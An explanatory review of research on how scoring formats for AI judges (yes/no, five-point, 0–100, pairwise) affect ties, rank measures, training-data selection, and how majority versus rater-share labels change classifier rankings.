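Many developers need only one score per answer, for example to pick good answers for training another model. The scoring format then limits what a judge can express. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three judges score the same 15,406 AI answers in five formats, including yes or no, 1 to 5, and 0 to 100.

The judges used only 33 to 37 of the 101 numbers on the 0–100 scale, mostly multiples of five, so the scale was less fine than it looks. The researchers measured each scale's real resolution as the number of equally used levels that would produce the same spread of scores. This was 7 to 12 levels for the 0–100 scale and 3.3 to 4.4 for the five-point scale. When the judges scored answers yes or no, two or more answers tied for the best score on 77% to 78% of prompts, so the selection among them was random.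 On the 0–100 scale, this happened on 40% to 47% of prompts.

Some common measures hide this weakness. Suppose the correct order of three answers is a, b, c, and the judge accepts both a and b, leaving them tied. A developer who uses this judge to find the best answer will pick a only half the time. One version of Kendall's rank correlation adjusts for ties and gives the judge 0.82. Another counts the tied pair as a failure to rank and gives 0.67. The yes-or-no format was the best for two of the three judges under the first version and the worst for two of them under the second.

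Asking a judge to compare two answers introduced a different error. When one judge, Nemotron, compared an answer with an identical copy, it declared a tie only 42% of the time and usually preferred the copy shown first.

The ties came from combining the format with the rule that judges always give their most probable verdict. Using the judges' probabilities instead, as Wang and colleagues do, would break most of the ties. The reference scores came from GPT-4, not people, so the experiment can't show which format best reflects human ratings or their spread.

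### When merged labels give the same ranking

The differences between formats mostly disappeared when Gondara and colleagues used one judge's scores to select training data and fine-tuned 66 models. Selected data beat random data, but no format reliably beat another, even though different formats had selected largely different examples. The experiment could usually detect differences of 3 to 5 percentage points in how often a model's answers won, so it may have missed smaller effects. A developer selecting training data has little reason to use anything more elaborate than a five-point scale.

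The gain from response sets also depends on the task. On one dataset that tests whether one sentence follows from another, Guerdan and colleagues found that selecting a judge by ordinary agreement with forced choices gave the same result as using response sets, when the goal was to estimate how common an answer is. Across all the tasks, selecting by the KL divergence from people's shares to the judge's worked almost as well as using response sets, as long as fewer than about 20% to 30% of the people who gave the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. Simple agreement with the majority label was less reliable even when such people were rare. Anyone with several forced-choice ratings per item can calculate the KL divergence without collecting more.

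Majority labels are enough for scoring a classifier when raters largely agree, but not when they are closely split. Suppose there are two possible labels and a share $m$ of raters give an item the majority label. A classifier that gives that label agrees with a share $m$ of the raters, and one that gives the other label agrees with $1-m$. The difference, $2m-1$, is 0.9 for a 95–5 split but only 0.1 for a 55–45 split, yet accuracy on majority labels counts an error on either item equally.

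Suppose two classifiers give different answers on only thirteen items. On ten of these, raters split 55–45 and only classifier A matches the majority. On the other three, raters split 95–5 and only classifier B matches it. A is seven items ahead on majority labels, but B is better when each answer is scored by the share of raters who agree with it, because A gains $10 \times (0.55 - 0.45) = 1$ and B gains $3 \times (0.95 - 0.05) = 2.7$.

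The order can reverse only if one classifier does better mainly on contested items and the other mainly on clear ones. If A matches the majority on every item that B does and on some others, A stays ahead however divided the raters are. The two methods will almost always agree on tasks like word meaning, where nearly every item has an $m$ close to 1. Gordon and colleagues found that scores on toxicity fall sharply, but they tested only one real toxicity classifier, so their results don't show whether the ranking of classifiers would change.

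Items on which two classifiers give the same answer don't affect the difference between their scores. An evaluator who only wants to know which classifier is better can therefore collect extra ratings just for the items on which they disagree. If the classifiers agree on 95% of 10,000 comments, the evaluator needs large panels for 500 comments instead of 10,000.
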